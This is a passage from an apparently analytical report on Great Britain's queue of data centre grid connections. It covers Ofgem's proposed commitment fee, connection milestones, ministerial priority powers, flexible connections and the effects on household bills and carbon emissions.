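| 2029 | 14.7% (£210 million) | 14.5% (£205 million) | 14.2% (£192 million) |
| 2032 | 14.7% (£163 million) | 14.3% (£153 million) | 13.6% (£131 million) |
| 2035 | 14.7% (£127 million) | 14.0% (£113 million) | 13.0% (£84 million) |

In the worst case, the project's return falls from 14.7% to 13.0%. Ofgem concluded that fees in this range would not materially affect viable projects, although the project loses a third of its value in that case.

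The whole loss comes from having cash tied up. A developer that deposits £71.25 million at the end of 2026 and gets it back nine years later, without interest, loses:

£71.25 million × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1095⁹) = £43 million

That equals the fall from £127 million to £84 million in the table. Ofgem points out that a cash deposit is the most expensive way to provide security. A developer with a bank guarantee would therefore lose less.

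Other assumptions make the fee look milder than it would be. Ofgem chose the rent and running costs so that the project would earn about 15% before the fee, well above the 10.95% cost of capital. A project that would have earned 12% would fall below the cost of capital if it lost the same 1.7 percentage points. Ofgem also assumed that every project connects on time, but network delays are common, and each one would tie up the developer's money for longer. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) cites a February Ofgem document on 340 projects that had been promised protected connection dates, of which 210 were going to have their date or connection point changed.

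The biggest omission is the risk of losing the money. In Ofgem's model the developer always builds the data centre and always gets its deposit back, but real developers don't know whether they will get planning permission or find a customer. Ofgem's figures can be used to estimate how confident a developer would need to be. If the project succeeds, the developer gains the value in the table, and if it fails, it loses the deposit. Leaving aside other development costs, the offer is worth accepting only if the chance of success is higher than:

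deposit ÷ (deposit + project value with the fee)

For a 2035 connection and a 7.5% fee, this is 71.25 ÷ (71.25 + 84), or 46%.

| Connection year | Chance of success needed, fee at 2.5% | Chance of success needed, fee at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | 27% |
| 2032 | 13% | 35% |
| 2035 | 17% | 46% |

The lower fee would therefore still allow a serious developer to pursue a risky project. The higher fee would rule out a 2035 project with a 40% chance of success, though those may be fairly good odds for a site nine years from opening.

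The calculation differs for developers who plan to sell a site with a grid connection rather than build on it. In the earlier illustration, a developer who stood to gain £10 million from a sale needed only a 2% chance of success. If that site were 100 MW, even the 2.5% fee would raise the required chance to about 71%. With a gain of £100 million, the required chance would be only about 19%. The effect on speculators therefore depends on what connected land sells for, and Ofgem said it could not work out the market value of scarce network capacity. If the gains are modest, 2.5% is probably enough to stop developers from collecting sites cheaply, and a higher rate would mainly hurt real projects with distant dates.

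Developers that stay could gain if others leave, because they might connect sooner. In Ofgem's model, connecting three years earlier would make up for even the highest fee, since a project connecting in 2032 with that fee is worth £131 million, slightly more than one connecting in 2035 with no fee. Ofgem says its earlier reforms accelerated about 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years. But Electrical Review's *Ofgem targets speculative data centre projects holding grid capacity* points out that capacity is specific to a location, so a project leaving in one place may not help a developer waiting for a new substation elsewhere.

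### Checks on customers, equipment and finance

The second measure is a set of milestones for data centres, in addition to those that already apply to everyone in the queue. Ofgem proposed them for sites with at least 10 MW of computing equipment, so they would also apply to some projects too small to be charged the fee.

| Deadline | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Six months after signing the connection contract | A non-binding agreement with a customer, or evidence that the developer will run the site itself |
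| 12 to 30 months before connection | A firm order for transformers, switchgear or other electrical equipment with a long delivery time |
| 9 to 18 months before connection | Finance, a certified design and, for sites to be leased or sold, a binding customer contract |

The deadlines fall earliest for projects whose connection is five years or more away. A developer could show that it had finance through an investment-grade credit rating or legally committed support, such as a bank's letter of credit. Its design would need a certificate under one of three recognised standards. Ofgem favoured requiring a customer contract for at least 20% of the site's computing capacity, lasting at least a year. It also considered accepting a contract of any size, or requiring 50%, which it thought could be difficult for co-location providers with many tenants. A developer that missed a deadline could lose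 its place and the fee.

The first check is weak because a non-binding agreement commits a technology company to nothing, so a company talking to four developers could sign one with each. The stronger checks come late. A developer with a connection date at the end of 2035 would not need a binding customer contract until mid-2034. The existing milestones would require it to start work on planning permission four years before connection and obtain it 30 months before. A speculative project could therefore stay in the queue into the 2030s without failing a check, and during those years Ofgem would be relying mainly on the fee.

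The customer deadline also doesn't fit the returns model. Ofgem wants to check that a developer has a customer before the developer makes its final investment decision and starts building. But the deadline is never more than 18 months before connection, and the model allows two years for construction, so a developer on that timetable would already be building when the evidence was due. The check would still identify developers that had not started building, but it would come too late to stop others from building without a customer.

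Checks of this kind had wider support than the fee, with 86 of the 120 respondents in favour and six against. Ofgem rejected a test based on developers' past projects, which could have put new companies at a disadvantage. It also decided against tests based on flexible power use and against requiring planning permission to enter the queue. Among respondents who said which kind of permission they would accept as a test, 21 preferred outline permission and four wanted full permission. Outline permission approves a development in principle but leaves the details until later.

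### Existing securities and CMP417

Developers already provide securities, which protect consumers from paying for equipment that a network company installs for a customer who then withdraws. Demand projects generally have to cover the full cost of their connection at or soon after acceptance, while generators and batteries follow a different method. CMP417, a proposed change to the industry code, would move demand projects to the generators' method.

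The panel that oversees the code unanimously recommended CMP417 in July 2026. Ofgem had not yet ruled on it but assumed in its analysis of the fee that this change or a similar one would go ahead. To see how the fee and CMP417 would combine, Ofgem examined 19 data centre projects. Their securities averaged 11.2% of building cost under the existing rules and would start at an average of 0.2% under CMP417.

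| Arrangement | Average share of building cost | For a 100 MW project |
|---|---|---|
| Existing securities | 11.2% | £106 million |
| CMP417 without the fee | 0.2% | £2 million |
| CMP417 with the fee at 2.5% | 2.7% | £26 million |
| CMP417 with the fee at 7.5% | 7.7% | £73 million |

The average project in the sample would therefore provide less security than it does now, even with the highest fee. This weakens the objection that the fee would add to an existing burden, at least if Ofgem approves CMP417. If Ofgem introduced the fee without CMP417, the average would rise to between 13.7% and 18.7% of building cost. The effect would vary widely between projects, because existing securities in the sample ranged from 0.9% to 46% of building cost.

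If securities averaging 11% did not keep speculative projects out of the queue, it is not obvious why a fee of 2.5% would. The difference is probably in how much a developer would lose by leaving. Existing securities cover the network company's costs, which may be small in the early years, so a developer that leaves early may get most of its money back. With the commitment fee, it would lose the full amount whether it left after one year or eight. Ofgem does not make this comparison, which would strengthen its case.

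Several respondents asked Ofgem to avoid charging developers twice, and a few wanted to offset the fee against securities. Ofgem said in June that it would apply both the fee and the securities in full. In its July paper, it explained that they serve different purposes because one recovers the cost of wasted work and the other discourages developers from holding places they will not use.

### The main objections

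A few respondents to the February consultation warned that a high fee would favour large companies over small ones. In its July proposals, Ofgem scaled the fee to each project's capacity, exempted those below 40 MW and allowed guarantees in place of cash. It also argued that a developer who cannot provide the security has probably failed to interest customers and investors, who can judge the project better than a regulator can.

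*Datacentre connections*, which Frontier Economics published in August, is largely an attack on that argument. The paper does not name a client or funder. Its main objection is that a developer may have to accept a grid connection seven years ahead, while the largest technology companies secure space only around 24 to 36 months in advance, according to a report it cites from the property firm CBRE. A developer with a 500 MW project would therefore have to carry a commitment of roughly £120 million to £360 million for four or five years before its customer was ready to sign. Frontier concludes that the fee would measure the size of a developer's balance sheet more than the quality of its project.

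This is a good objection, and Ofgem cannot answer it with its returns model, which leaves out the risk of forfeiture. Ofgem took account of late customers when it designed the milestones, so it asks for a binding contract only near the end, but it did not take account of them for the fee.

Frontier also expects the fee to drive out specialist developers that do useful work, such as assembling land and obtaining planning permission. Technology companies might then find fewer sites ready to buy in Great Britain and build abroad. Ofgem expects these developers to complete their projects or sell them earlier to someone who can pay the fee. That seems plausible for good sites close to connection, but a buyer seems less likely to take on the fee in 2027 for a site that is not due to connect until 2035.

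Frontier instead proposes requiring outline planning permission and a smaller security that would rise as the connection approached. Ofgem had already rejected planning permission as an entry test. According to Frontier, Ofgem's concerns included differences between local authorities and the risk that permission would lapse during a long wait. Frontier replies that developers could be asked to renew or extend their permission as the project progressed, which would also test their commitment. The rising security resembles design 2, the most popular in February. By Ofgem's scoring, it would do less to deter new applicants but more to make existing ones reconsider, and existing applicants accounted for the 73 GW in the queue that July.

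Some respondents objected to the risk of losing money because of delays they could not control, such as a slow planning decision. Ofgem partly addresses this by returning the fee at energisation rather than tying refunds to planning consent, but a developer that is refused permission and has to withdraw still loses the full sum. A few others wanted to exempt projects that already had contracts. Ofgem refused because those projects are the problem it is trying to solve, and offered the grace periods instead.

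Uptime Intelligence's *Cutting grid connection queues* (2026) suggests that the fee may appeal to authorities in other countries but could damage Britain's digital strategy. Uptime Intelligence's parent, the Uptime Institute, has an interest in the wider package because it issues one of the three design certificates Ofgem would accept.

### Fees abroad and the generation queue

Respondents pointed Ofgem to charges elsewhere. Spain charges €40,000 per MW and Texas $50,000, and Ofgem found what appears to be a $70,000 charge by a utility in Georgia, in the United States, based on the power a customer reserves. All of these are far below Ofgem's proposed range, which starts at £237,500. Even if a dollar were worth a pound, the Georgia charge would be less than a third of that minimum.

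None of the three examples shows how many projects a fee removes. Ofgem understands that the Spanish charge has had a limited effect on the data centre queue, possibly because the fee is low, but other features of the Spanish system could also explain it. The charges in Texas and Georgia are too recent to judge. The rules also differ on whether a developer loses the money if it withdraws, which matters at least as much as the amount. The examples are therefore of little use for choosing the percentage, which Ofgem called an exercise of regulatory judgement.

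Britain's own generation queue is a larger test case. It held more than 700 GW before the reform, according to Anthony at GridteamAI, who drew on NESO's figures. NESO kept 283 GW in Gate 2, so the queue shrank by about 60%. Most of the capacity that lost a fixed date lost it because developers opted out of a firm offer.

If the data centre queue shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 75.8 GW to about 31 GW, still more than four times the 6.7 GW that NESO expects developers to add by 2036. The comparison is loose for two reasons. The government's plan capped generation and storage but not data centres, and developers in Gate 1 can apply again, so some of those that opted out may be waiting to do so. But the exercise does show that many developers will give up a firm place when they have to commit to it, even without a fee of tens of millions of pounds.

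Generators now face their own progression commitment fee, which is the model for design 2 and would make a closer comparison. A few respondents suggested waiting to see how that fee worked before charging data centres. In its July paper, Ofgem did not report any withdrawals caused by the generators' fee.

Ofgem took comments on its proposals until 16 September and said it would decide later in 2026. On 20 November Anthony at GridteamAI still described the fee as proposed, and Ofgem had announced no decision by 7 December, when it published the new queue figures that Campbell reported. The identified queue was slightly larger than in July, so there was no sign of a rush to leave. Developers have little reason to leave yet, because until the fee takes effect they can keep their places, wait to see what percentage Ofgem chooses, and still withdraw without paying it.

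## Priority and flexible connections: proposals, trials and modelling

If the fee does drive developers out of the queue, the capacity they leave behind would, under present arrangements, typically go to the next project in line, whatever that project is. The UK Government would rather choose which projects get it. Its consultation *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), which ran from 11 March to 15 April, explained how ministers could move favoured projects forward.

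Changing the order in which projects connect would not change how much power each needs at the peak. Flexible connections, which Ofgem is also developing, could change that amount.

### How ministers would move a project forward

The government proposed three mechanisms to help strategic projects connect. NESO and the network companies could give a strategic project the capacity that another project gives up. They could also reserve future capacity for it, including a substation bay for its connection and a placeholder in the queue. Finally, NESO could put strategic projects first when it next works through a batch of applications.

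NESO can already designate projects for priority, but only in five categories, such as projects critical to security of supply. A developer applies and NESO judges the case. The government's draft rules would add a sixth category, for demand projects that ministers have identified. Ministers would publish the list with their reasons, and NESO would treat the projects as if it had designated them itself, without judging each case.

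The powers come from the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025. The powers to amend industry rules and individual contracts, which Ofgem also plans to rely on, are time-limited and can be used only to improve the connections process, which can include changing the order of connections. A separate, permanent power in section 18 lets the energy secretary designate strategic plans, to which NESO and the network companies must "have regard". That duty normally leaves some room to depart from a plan, so the list would take effect mainly through the change to NESO's methods.

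The priority rules would at first cover only the transmission system. Distribution projects need separate changes, which the government has promised to work on.

In a later phase, the government may set regional targets for data centres in a national strategy and align connections with them. Data centres would then, in effect, face the test of need that already applies to wind farms and batteries. This is the only one of the government's own proposals that could cap the size of the data centre queue.

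### The AI Growth Zones

Ministers most want to speed up projects in the AI Growth Zones. There are five zones, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). Each could support more than 500 MW of data centres, and developers there can expect faster connections and cheaper electricity. Together the zones could take at least 2.5 GW, more than a third of what NESO expects developers to add nationwide by 2036.

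The figures attached to the zones need the same care as the queue. When the government announced the North East zone in September 2025, it said the zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. According to EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, a freedom of information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption showed that this was not committed money. Officials had estimated how much more investment it would take to use the site's electricity supply. Ten large data centres there had also received planning permission six months before the announcement. (EuropeanPowell advised on the campaign group's report.)

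### What has happened since March

The government promised a summary of responses within 12 weeks of the closing date, by early July. At the end of May it was still analysing them. The next large step was HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October. It sets tests on energy costs, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and security. The tests are voluntary for most data centres, but a "strategic" one must pass them to get extra help.

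According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), ministers will reserve and reallocate grid connections, look with NESO for places that may have capacity before 2030, and help strategic data centres take over other developers' pre-2030 connection contracts. The AI minister will chair a Ministerial Control Centre that will run the effort. For a few exceptional projects, the help may include temporary on-site power generation.

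The government has still not defined "strategic", so developers do not know how to qualify for the reward. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports lawyers' concern that uncertainty about the conditions could complicate investment decisions.

The offer to transfer contracts could also work against Ofgem's fee, which is meant to discourage developers from collecting places in the queue. If the holder of an early connection date can charge for it, ministers would be finding buyers for those developers.

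HM Treasury also says the country needs 6 GW of *AI* data centre capacity by 2030, whereas Clark and colleagues give 6 GW as the need for all data centres. The difference matters because operators built much of the existing 2 GW for purposes other than AI.

On the same day, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a consultation on its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). Developers of large data centres in England can ask to join the regime for nationally significant infrastructure, in which a minister decides the application instead of the local council. The statement will guide the minister and the planning inspectors who examine these applications. It may also carry weight in Scottish and Welsh decisions. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027. Quicker consent would help developers meet the planning milestones in their connection contracts,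 although the statement does not provide any grid capacity.

### Should ministers choose?

The argument for ministers choosing which projects get priority is that ranking them by application date ignores their value to the country, and a place in the queue has cost far less than it is worth. Delay can also end a project. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reports that Microsoft withdrew from a planned AI data centre in Essex after delays in securing power threatened its timetable. Network companies can also start building earlier for large sites if they know which ones ministers will back.

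Much depends on how ministers choose projects, and the best guide so far is the selection process for the Connections Accelerator Service, a government team that has helped important projects with grid problems since December 2025. A government department or regional mayor nominates a project, and officials score it from one to four on each criterion. The economic criteria are capital investment, long-term jobs and fit with the industrial strategy. Projects with a social purpose, such as hospitals and prisons, are judged on a separate set of criteria, and officials can raise a project's score on national security grounds.

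Data centres meet these criteria better on investment than on jobs. They cost about £9.5 million per MW, so a developer that asks for more megawatts can show more investment, but they create few permanent jobs. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus in Blyth, in the North East, that should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million.

The published criteria do not require projects to have a customer, which is a serious gap, although sponsors must check that their projects are credible. Koopman reports that the research group Science Works found only 13% of planned data centre capacity under construction and more than two-fifths without announced tenants. If ministers reserve capacity for a site without a customer, they will recreate the problem in the queue, except that nobody else will be able to use the capacity.

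Critics also worry about who has access to ministers. Businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations in ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, according to EuropeanPowell. A developer with a good project but no access could reasonably wonder how to get nominated, though the figure doesn't show that any choice was wrong. Environmental campaigners object to the bargain itself. In *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026), the Scottish campaigner Kat Jones says the Covenant will "throw our climate commitments under the bus".

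Capacity that ministers reallocate would otherwise have gone to the next projects in line. The government acknowledged that these projects might face costly delays, which it did not quantify, and it expected the benefits of reallocation to be modest at first. It also asked about auctions, which would show how much each bidder values capacity. But an auction would probably favour the largest technology companies, and a hospital could hardly compete with them.

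A short list seems defensible if ministers require each project on it to have at least a customer, finance and a deadline, as Ofgem wants to require of all other projects.

### Faster and more flexible connections

Ofgem set out its part of the work in its *Connect Update* of 16 June 2026. One option is a phased connection, in which a data centre gets its capacity in stages and can open while network companies are still upgrading lines elsewhere. The developer may lose little by waiting for full capacity, because data centres usually fill slowly.

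Ofgem is also considering whether to make developers disclose how fast they expect their demand to grow and how much of their capacity they expect to use. These disclosures would make the 50 GW figure easier to interpret.

A non-firm connection may also let a site connect sooner. Developers have suggested a new "N-1 connection", which would depart from the grid's usual planning standard. Engineers normally design the network so that it can lose a piece of equipment without cutting customers off. A site with an N-1 connection would presumably accept less of that protection so that it could use capacity the network now keeps spare.

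In NESO's survey, 81% of projects said they were open to arrangements like these, but developers told Ofgem they often did not know what was available. Network companies hesitated to discuss special terms because they had so many enquiries and feared accusations of discrimination. Ofgem replied that the current rules already allow such offers.

The most contentious proposal is a compulsory backstop, which Ofgem is studying, that would force data centres to cut their electricity use when the system is under severe strain. The government raised a similar condition in March. Ofgem argues that if NESO could count on such cuts, it could plan less cautiously and connect more data centres sooner. Developers reply that lenders dislike open-ended interruptions. Both have a point, but nobody can promise a lender a fixed number of cuts, and Ofgem expects its analysis to give only a range.

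### Letting developers build their own connections

Some developers want to build the high-voltage equipment between their site and the grid themselves. They can already do this and hand it over to the network company, but only in limited cases, such as when the site is within 2 km of the grid and no other customer is likely to share the equipment. In Ireland, where most customers use this option, some projects finished about 11 months sooner and cost about 20% less. These figures come from case studies of successful projects, so they are not average savings.

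Other developers want to keep the equipment, but they need a transmission licence or an exemption from the government to do so. Ofgem designed the licence for much larger networks and is working on a simpler one. It also wants developers in England and Wales to be able to connect directly at high voltage, as they can in Scotland.

Ofgem planned to consult on self-build and compulsory cuts in the autumn, before NESO reopened for applications, which it expected in late 2026. In a press release of 29 September 2026, *Great British Grid to speed up connections and cut bills*, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero promised to expand self-build. However, a private cable only connects a site to the existing grid, and if the lines beyond it are full, the site still has to wait for someone to reinforce them.

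### What a 25% cut does to 1 GW

A data centre with a 1 GW contract adds to the national peak only the power it draws during the peak half-hour. The table shows how much that could be, depending on how busy the site is and whether it reduces its demand then.

| What the site does at the peak | Draw from the grid |
|---|---|
| Runs at full capacity | 1.00 GW |
| Runs at full capacity, then cuts by 25% | 0.75 GW |
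| Runs at 60% of capacity | 0.60 GW |
| Runs at 60% of capacity, then cuts by 25% | 0.45 GW |
| Runs entirely on its own batteries | 0 GW |

The cut costs the site little energy. If it went from full capacity to 75% for three hours on 20 evenings a year, it would give up:

0.25 GW × 3 hours × 20 = 15 GWh

That is 0.17% of the 8,760 GWh it would use at full load all year. To run entirely on batteries for three hours, it would need 3 GWh of storage and would then have to recharge without creating a second peak.

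If developers built all 50 GW and every site ran at full capacity, a 25% cut would lower demand from the sites to 37.5 GW, below the winter peak of 45 GW. Even that total is implausible, because most of the doubt about the 50 GW is about whether developers will build the sites. Flexibility matters more for the data centres that NESO expects. With 8.7 GW connected in 2036, a 25% cut would reduce demand by up to 2.2 GW, more than a third of the spare supply NESO expects this winter.

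### Trials so far

Two trials give an idea of whether AI data centres can make such cuts. The British one took place in London over five days in December 2025. National Grid and Emerald AI, which makes software for managing data centres' power use, tested a cluster of 96 Nvidia chips at a site run by the cloud company Nebius. They sent it more than 200 simulated requests from the grid. National Grid says the cluster cut its power use by up to 40% while its critical work carried on.

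*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results from a trial on 256 chips in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. The trial cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours at times of peak demand. The software, again Emerald AI's, sorted jobs by how much it could slow them, from not at all to half their normal speed. It then slowed or paused the flexible jobs within those limits. The site needed no new hardware or batteries.

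These results show that the method works on real equipment, and they answer the objection that AI computing must always run at full power. But the chips in each cluster would draw well under 1 MW, while the 40 largest projects in Britain's queue average 785 MW. Emerald AI also sells the software, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

Both trials also measured only the computing cluster, not the whole building. HM Treasury wants new data centres to achieve a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3, which means a site draws 1.3 MW in total for every 1 MW its computers use. If cooling and other equipment kept drawing the same power, a 25% cut in the computers' power use would lower the site's total by only 19% (25 ÷ 1.3). A 1 GW site would free 0.19 GW, not 0.25 GW. Cooling needs would probably fall a little too, but perhaps not within three hours.

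Customers' needs may limit flexibility more than engineering does. The Phoenix team chose a representative mix of jobs and knew which could wait. A co-location provider does not control its tenants' servers, and its tenants may have paid for uninterrupted power. Stakeholders told Ofgem that data centres for training AI may be more flexible than those for cloud services. If inference already accounts for up to 80% of AI's computing, as the IET's figures suggest, the most flexible work may be a small part of the total. Some inference can wait, but chatbot users expect immediate answers.

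### How much could the grid accept?

The best-known modelling is a US study, *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They asked how much constant new demand 22 regional power systems could take if the new users cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed each system's past seasonal peak. Together these systems serve about 95% of US peak demand.

| Energy the new users give up each year | New demand the systems could take |
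|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

In the first case, the new users would have to reduce their demand for about 85 hours a year, on average for less than two hours at a time. They would give up 0.25% of a year's energy, which is equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown. Spread over 85 hours, that is an average cut of about a quarter, close to what the Phoenix cluster achieved. In about one in eight of those hours, however, they would have to cut demand by more than half, which neither trial demonstrated.

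The model leaves out bottlenecks in the transmission network, so its results depend on power being able to reach the new sites wherever developers put them. They also depend on enough power stations being available to meet the old peak whenever demand approaches it. Norris and colleagues presented their figures as an estimate of potential, not as a plan for connecting 76 GW.

A rough calculation for Britain shows the appeal of flexible connections. In February 2026, net system demand stayed at least 3.8 GW below January's peak, so 3.8 GW of new constant demand could have run all month without pushing the total above that peak. It would have had to cut back only on the winter's highest-demand days.

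### Cold spells without wind

The main weakness of the headroom calculation is that Britain's tightest hours depend on supply as well as demand. A February evening with 41 GW of demand and almost no wind can be harder to manage than a January evening with 45 GW and strong wind. Cold, still weather can last for days, much longer than the three-hour Phoenix cut.

A 1 GW data centre with 3 GWh of batteries could replace a quarter of its supply for 12 hours. To do so for five days, it would need 30 GWh of batteries, or it would have to do less computing. An operator that can delay a training run until midnight may not be able to delay it until next week, and customers would notice the delay. Unless the wind picked up enough overnight to recharge them, the batteries would also be empty after a day or so, when the electricity system needed them most.

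Short cuts in demand can still help with the early evening peak on each day of a long spell, provided there is spare power at night. But NESO would be unwise to count a three-hour cut as a full substitute for a power station that can run all week.

### When large sites disconnect suddenly

A planned cut in demand helps the grid because the operator knows it is coming, but an unplanned cut can harm it. On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia using about 1,500 MW dropped off the grid almost simultaneously. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's review, a fault on a high-voltage line caused a series of brief dips in voltage. The data centres' protection systems counted the dips and switched the sites to backup power, where many stayed until staff reconnected them by hand. The sudden loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, and operators had to bring it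 back down.

Each site was protecting its own computers, so the problem could arise without a fault at any of them. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, and a sudden loss of demand pushes the grid's frequency up. The same loss would matter more in Great Britain, whose grid is far smaller than the one that serves Virginia. It would be about 3% of the January peak, but at least 7.5% on a summer night with demand below 20 GW. The largest single project in Britain's queue has a contract for 1,500 MW.

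Badly designed flexibility could add to this risk. If many sites react to the same signal within seconds, or all return to full power when an event ends, the operator must manage a new swing in demand. Changing demand gradually and staggering the returns would avoid most of this problem. Rules could also require data centres to stay connected through brief dips in voltage, as many power stations already must. NESO has set up an expert group on the technical requirements for large users, and Ofgem says the standards must keep pace with the kind of demand now joining the system.

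## Estimated effects on bills, emissions and gas use

Data centres in the queue that developers build will use electricity, which changes household bills and carbon emissions. Contracts that developers never act on use no electricity but can still delay other projects. Researchers have published several estimates of the effects of building data centres, but the harm from the queue itself is much less well measured.

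### How a new user changes everyone else's bill

Network companies recover the cost of lines and substations by charging electricity users. Most of this cost is fixed, so the charge per unit rises when people use less electricity. The consultancy BCG's *To Cut Electricity Bills, Britain Needs to Use More, Not Less* attributes 39% of the rise in the electricity system's costs since 2015 to an 11% fall in demand. New lines add to the total. According to the think tank IPPR's *Flex factor*, network costs on the average household's annual bill have risen by £129 since 2022 and will rise by another £108 between 2026 and 2032 if nothing changes.

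A large new user can raise or lower bills. For example, if the networks cost £10 billion a year, customers used 250 TWh a year, and everyone paid the same rate, that rate would be 4p per kilowatt-hour (kWh). A household using 2,500 kWh a year would pay £100.

| Illustrative case | Network cost | Electricity used | Household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new data centres | £10 billion | 250 TWh | £100 |
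| Data centres add 20 TWh and the network has room | £10 billion | 270 TWh | £93 |
| They add 20 TWh and need new lines | £10.5 billion | 270 TWh | £97 |
| The companies build the lines but only 5 TWh appears | £10.5 billion | 255 TWh | £103 |

The same new lines lower the household's bill if data centres use them fully and raise it if most of the demand never comes. In this example, data centres must use at least 12.5 TWh for other customers to break even.

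Real charges are less favourable to households, because a site connected to the transmission system pays only about 45% as much per kWh in network charges as a low-voltage customer. BCG says this largely reflects the difference in the cost of serving them. Extra demand can also raise wholesale electricity prices if more expensive power stations have to run more often.

### Published estimates for household bills

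BCG calculates that 14 GW of new data centres would cut every household's bill by £35 a year by 2035. Its model estimates each part of the bill separately and simulates which power stations run in each half-hour. In its central scenario, the typical bill rises by £115 to £996 in 2035, without adjusting for inflation. The data centres would offset less than a third of that increase.

The £35 saving is close to a best case. BCG assumes that data centres go where the grid has room, cut their use when asked, pay for the costs they cause and need little new generation. It also assumes more than twice the 6.7 GW of capacity that NESO expects developers to add by 2036. If the saving shrank in proportion to capacity, it would be about £17 under NESO's forecast, and less if the sites used a smaller share of their capacity than BCG assumes.

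In a blog post, Boswall estimates that a household using 3,400 kWh would save £16 to £20 a year. The method is the same as in the illustration, comparing fixed charges divided by today's demand with the same charges divided by a larger total. That total includes an extra 45 TWh from data centres, about five times what NESO expects them to add between 2026 and 2031. Using NESO's figure instead reduces the saving to about £4.

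BCG's low-demand case is the nearest thing to a published estimate of the cost of overbuilding. In it, the country keeps building while total demand continues to fall slowly, and the typical bill in 2035 is £149 higher than in the central scenario. Data centres that never opened could account for only part of that increase, because it also includes the effect of missing demand from electric cars, heat pumps and everything else.

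Ofgem's proposed fee would not fully protect households against this, because it ends at energisation. BCG suggests that large users commit to paying for at least five to seven years, with financial guarantees. It cites Virginia, where large users must pay each month at least 85% of the network costs of serving them. A similar rule would move much of the risk in the last row of the table from households to the developer.

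In their evidence to the MPs' inquiry on data centres, *Submission to the UK government consultation*, Matikainen and Chanda (2026) cite price rises of up to 267% in five years near US data centre clusters. They acknowledge that the US and UK markets work differently, and the US figure is not a forecast for British bills.

### What Clean Power 2030 assumed

Clean Power 2030 is the government's plan for clean sources to produce at least 95% of Great Britain's electricity by 2030. Gas power stations without carbon capture would supply most of the rest.

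More demand makes the target harder to meet unless clean supply grows too. Suppose the country generates 300 TWh, of which 285 TWh (95%) is clean and 15 TWh comes from gas. If data centres add 15 TWh of demand and gas supplies all of it, gas generation doubles and the clean share falls to 90.5%.

Electrical Review's *Net zero could be at risk due to AI data centre demand* repeats a report in The Times that the 50 GW of proposed data centres was around five times what the government had assumed in planning for 2030. This implies the government assumed roughly 10 GW. But the 50 GW queue runs to 2039, and the projects due by 2030 total only about 10 GW, even if all of them arrive on time. If the second-hand figure is about right, the plan had room for all the data centres likely to exist by 2030.

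The government's assumptions for later years are less clear. In its plan for meeting the 2035 climate target, it said AI growth was "not factored into" emissions projections, according to Gabbatiss (2026) in a Carbon Brief analysis, *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*. Ed Miliband, writing to MPs as energy secretary on 20 February 2026, said the modelling did account for data centres through its projection of overall electricity demand. He also called their future demand "inherently uncertain", as the BBC's *Miliband says climate impact of data centres is uncertain* reported. The plan's statement and Miliband's could both be true, since a model can include growth in total demand without a separate figure for data centres. In that case, nobody outside government can check whether the allowance for them is large enough.

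### The government's revised emissions estimate

In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that AI computing in the UK would emit between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (MtCO2) in 2035. Gabbatiss showed in March 2026 that this could not be right. DSIT's high case had 11.2 GW of AI data centres, so even its top estimate works out at less than 2 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, while the government's aim for the grid in 2030 is 50 grams. Google's planning documents for a single data centre in Essex put the net increase in emissions at about 0.57 MtCO2 a year, four times DSIT's maximum for the whole country.

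DSIT removed the estimate after Carbon Brief asked about it, and published a new one in April. The correction notice to DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) gives a range of 34 to 123 MtCO2 for the ten years from 2025 to 2035, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's projected emissions over the period. In *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, Bambridge (2026) compared the new maximum with the old one, but the old figure covered one year and the new one covers ten. Averaged over the decade, the new range is 3.4 to 12.3 MtCO2 a year, which is still roughly 100 times the old range.

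DSIT based the new figures on a McKinsey model's projections of demand for computing. It worked out how many AI chips would be needed, converted that into electricity use, and multiplied the result by the carbon intensity of the grid. The low case combines the lowest demand with rapid decarbonisation, and the high case combines the highest demand with a pathway in which the UK misses net zero in 2050. The figures include emissions from constructing data centres and making their hardware, but not from mining the minerals or disposing of old equipment.

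Other researchers used simpler methods. They started with a capacity, assumed data centres would use 90% of it, and applied different mixes of power sources.

| Estimate | Data centres assumed | Power supply assumed | MtCO2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, July 2025, withdrawn | Up to 11.2 GW for AI | Almost carbon-free | 0.025 to 0.142 |
| DSIT, April 2026 | Several levels of AI demand | Fast to slow decarbonisation | 3.4 to 12.3 (ten-year average) |
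| Gabbatiss | 11.2 GW at 90% use | From 5% gas to mostly gas | About 2 to over 30 |
| Matikainen and Chanda | 6.3 to 20 GW at 90% use | Recent grid, plus some on-site gas | 6 to 37 |

Matikainen and Chanda's central estimate is 12 MtCO2 a year by 2035, about 3% of the UK's emissions in 2024. They describe it as an order-of-magnitude calculation. I think it is probably too high because it assumes that data centres will use 90% of their connected capacity. Existing ones use about a quarter, and NESO expects about 31% in 2036, which would reduce the central estimate to about 4 MtCO2. The estimate also uses the grid's carbon intensity from 2025 and early 2026, although the government plans a much cleaner grid by 2035. Their top figure assumes that every developer who reported an investment decision will build, and that gas use will be heavy both on the grid and on site.

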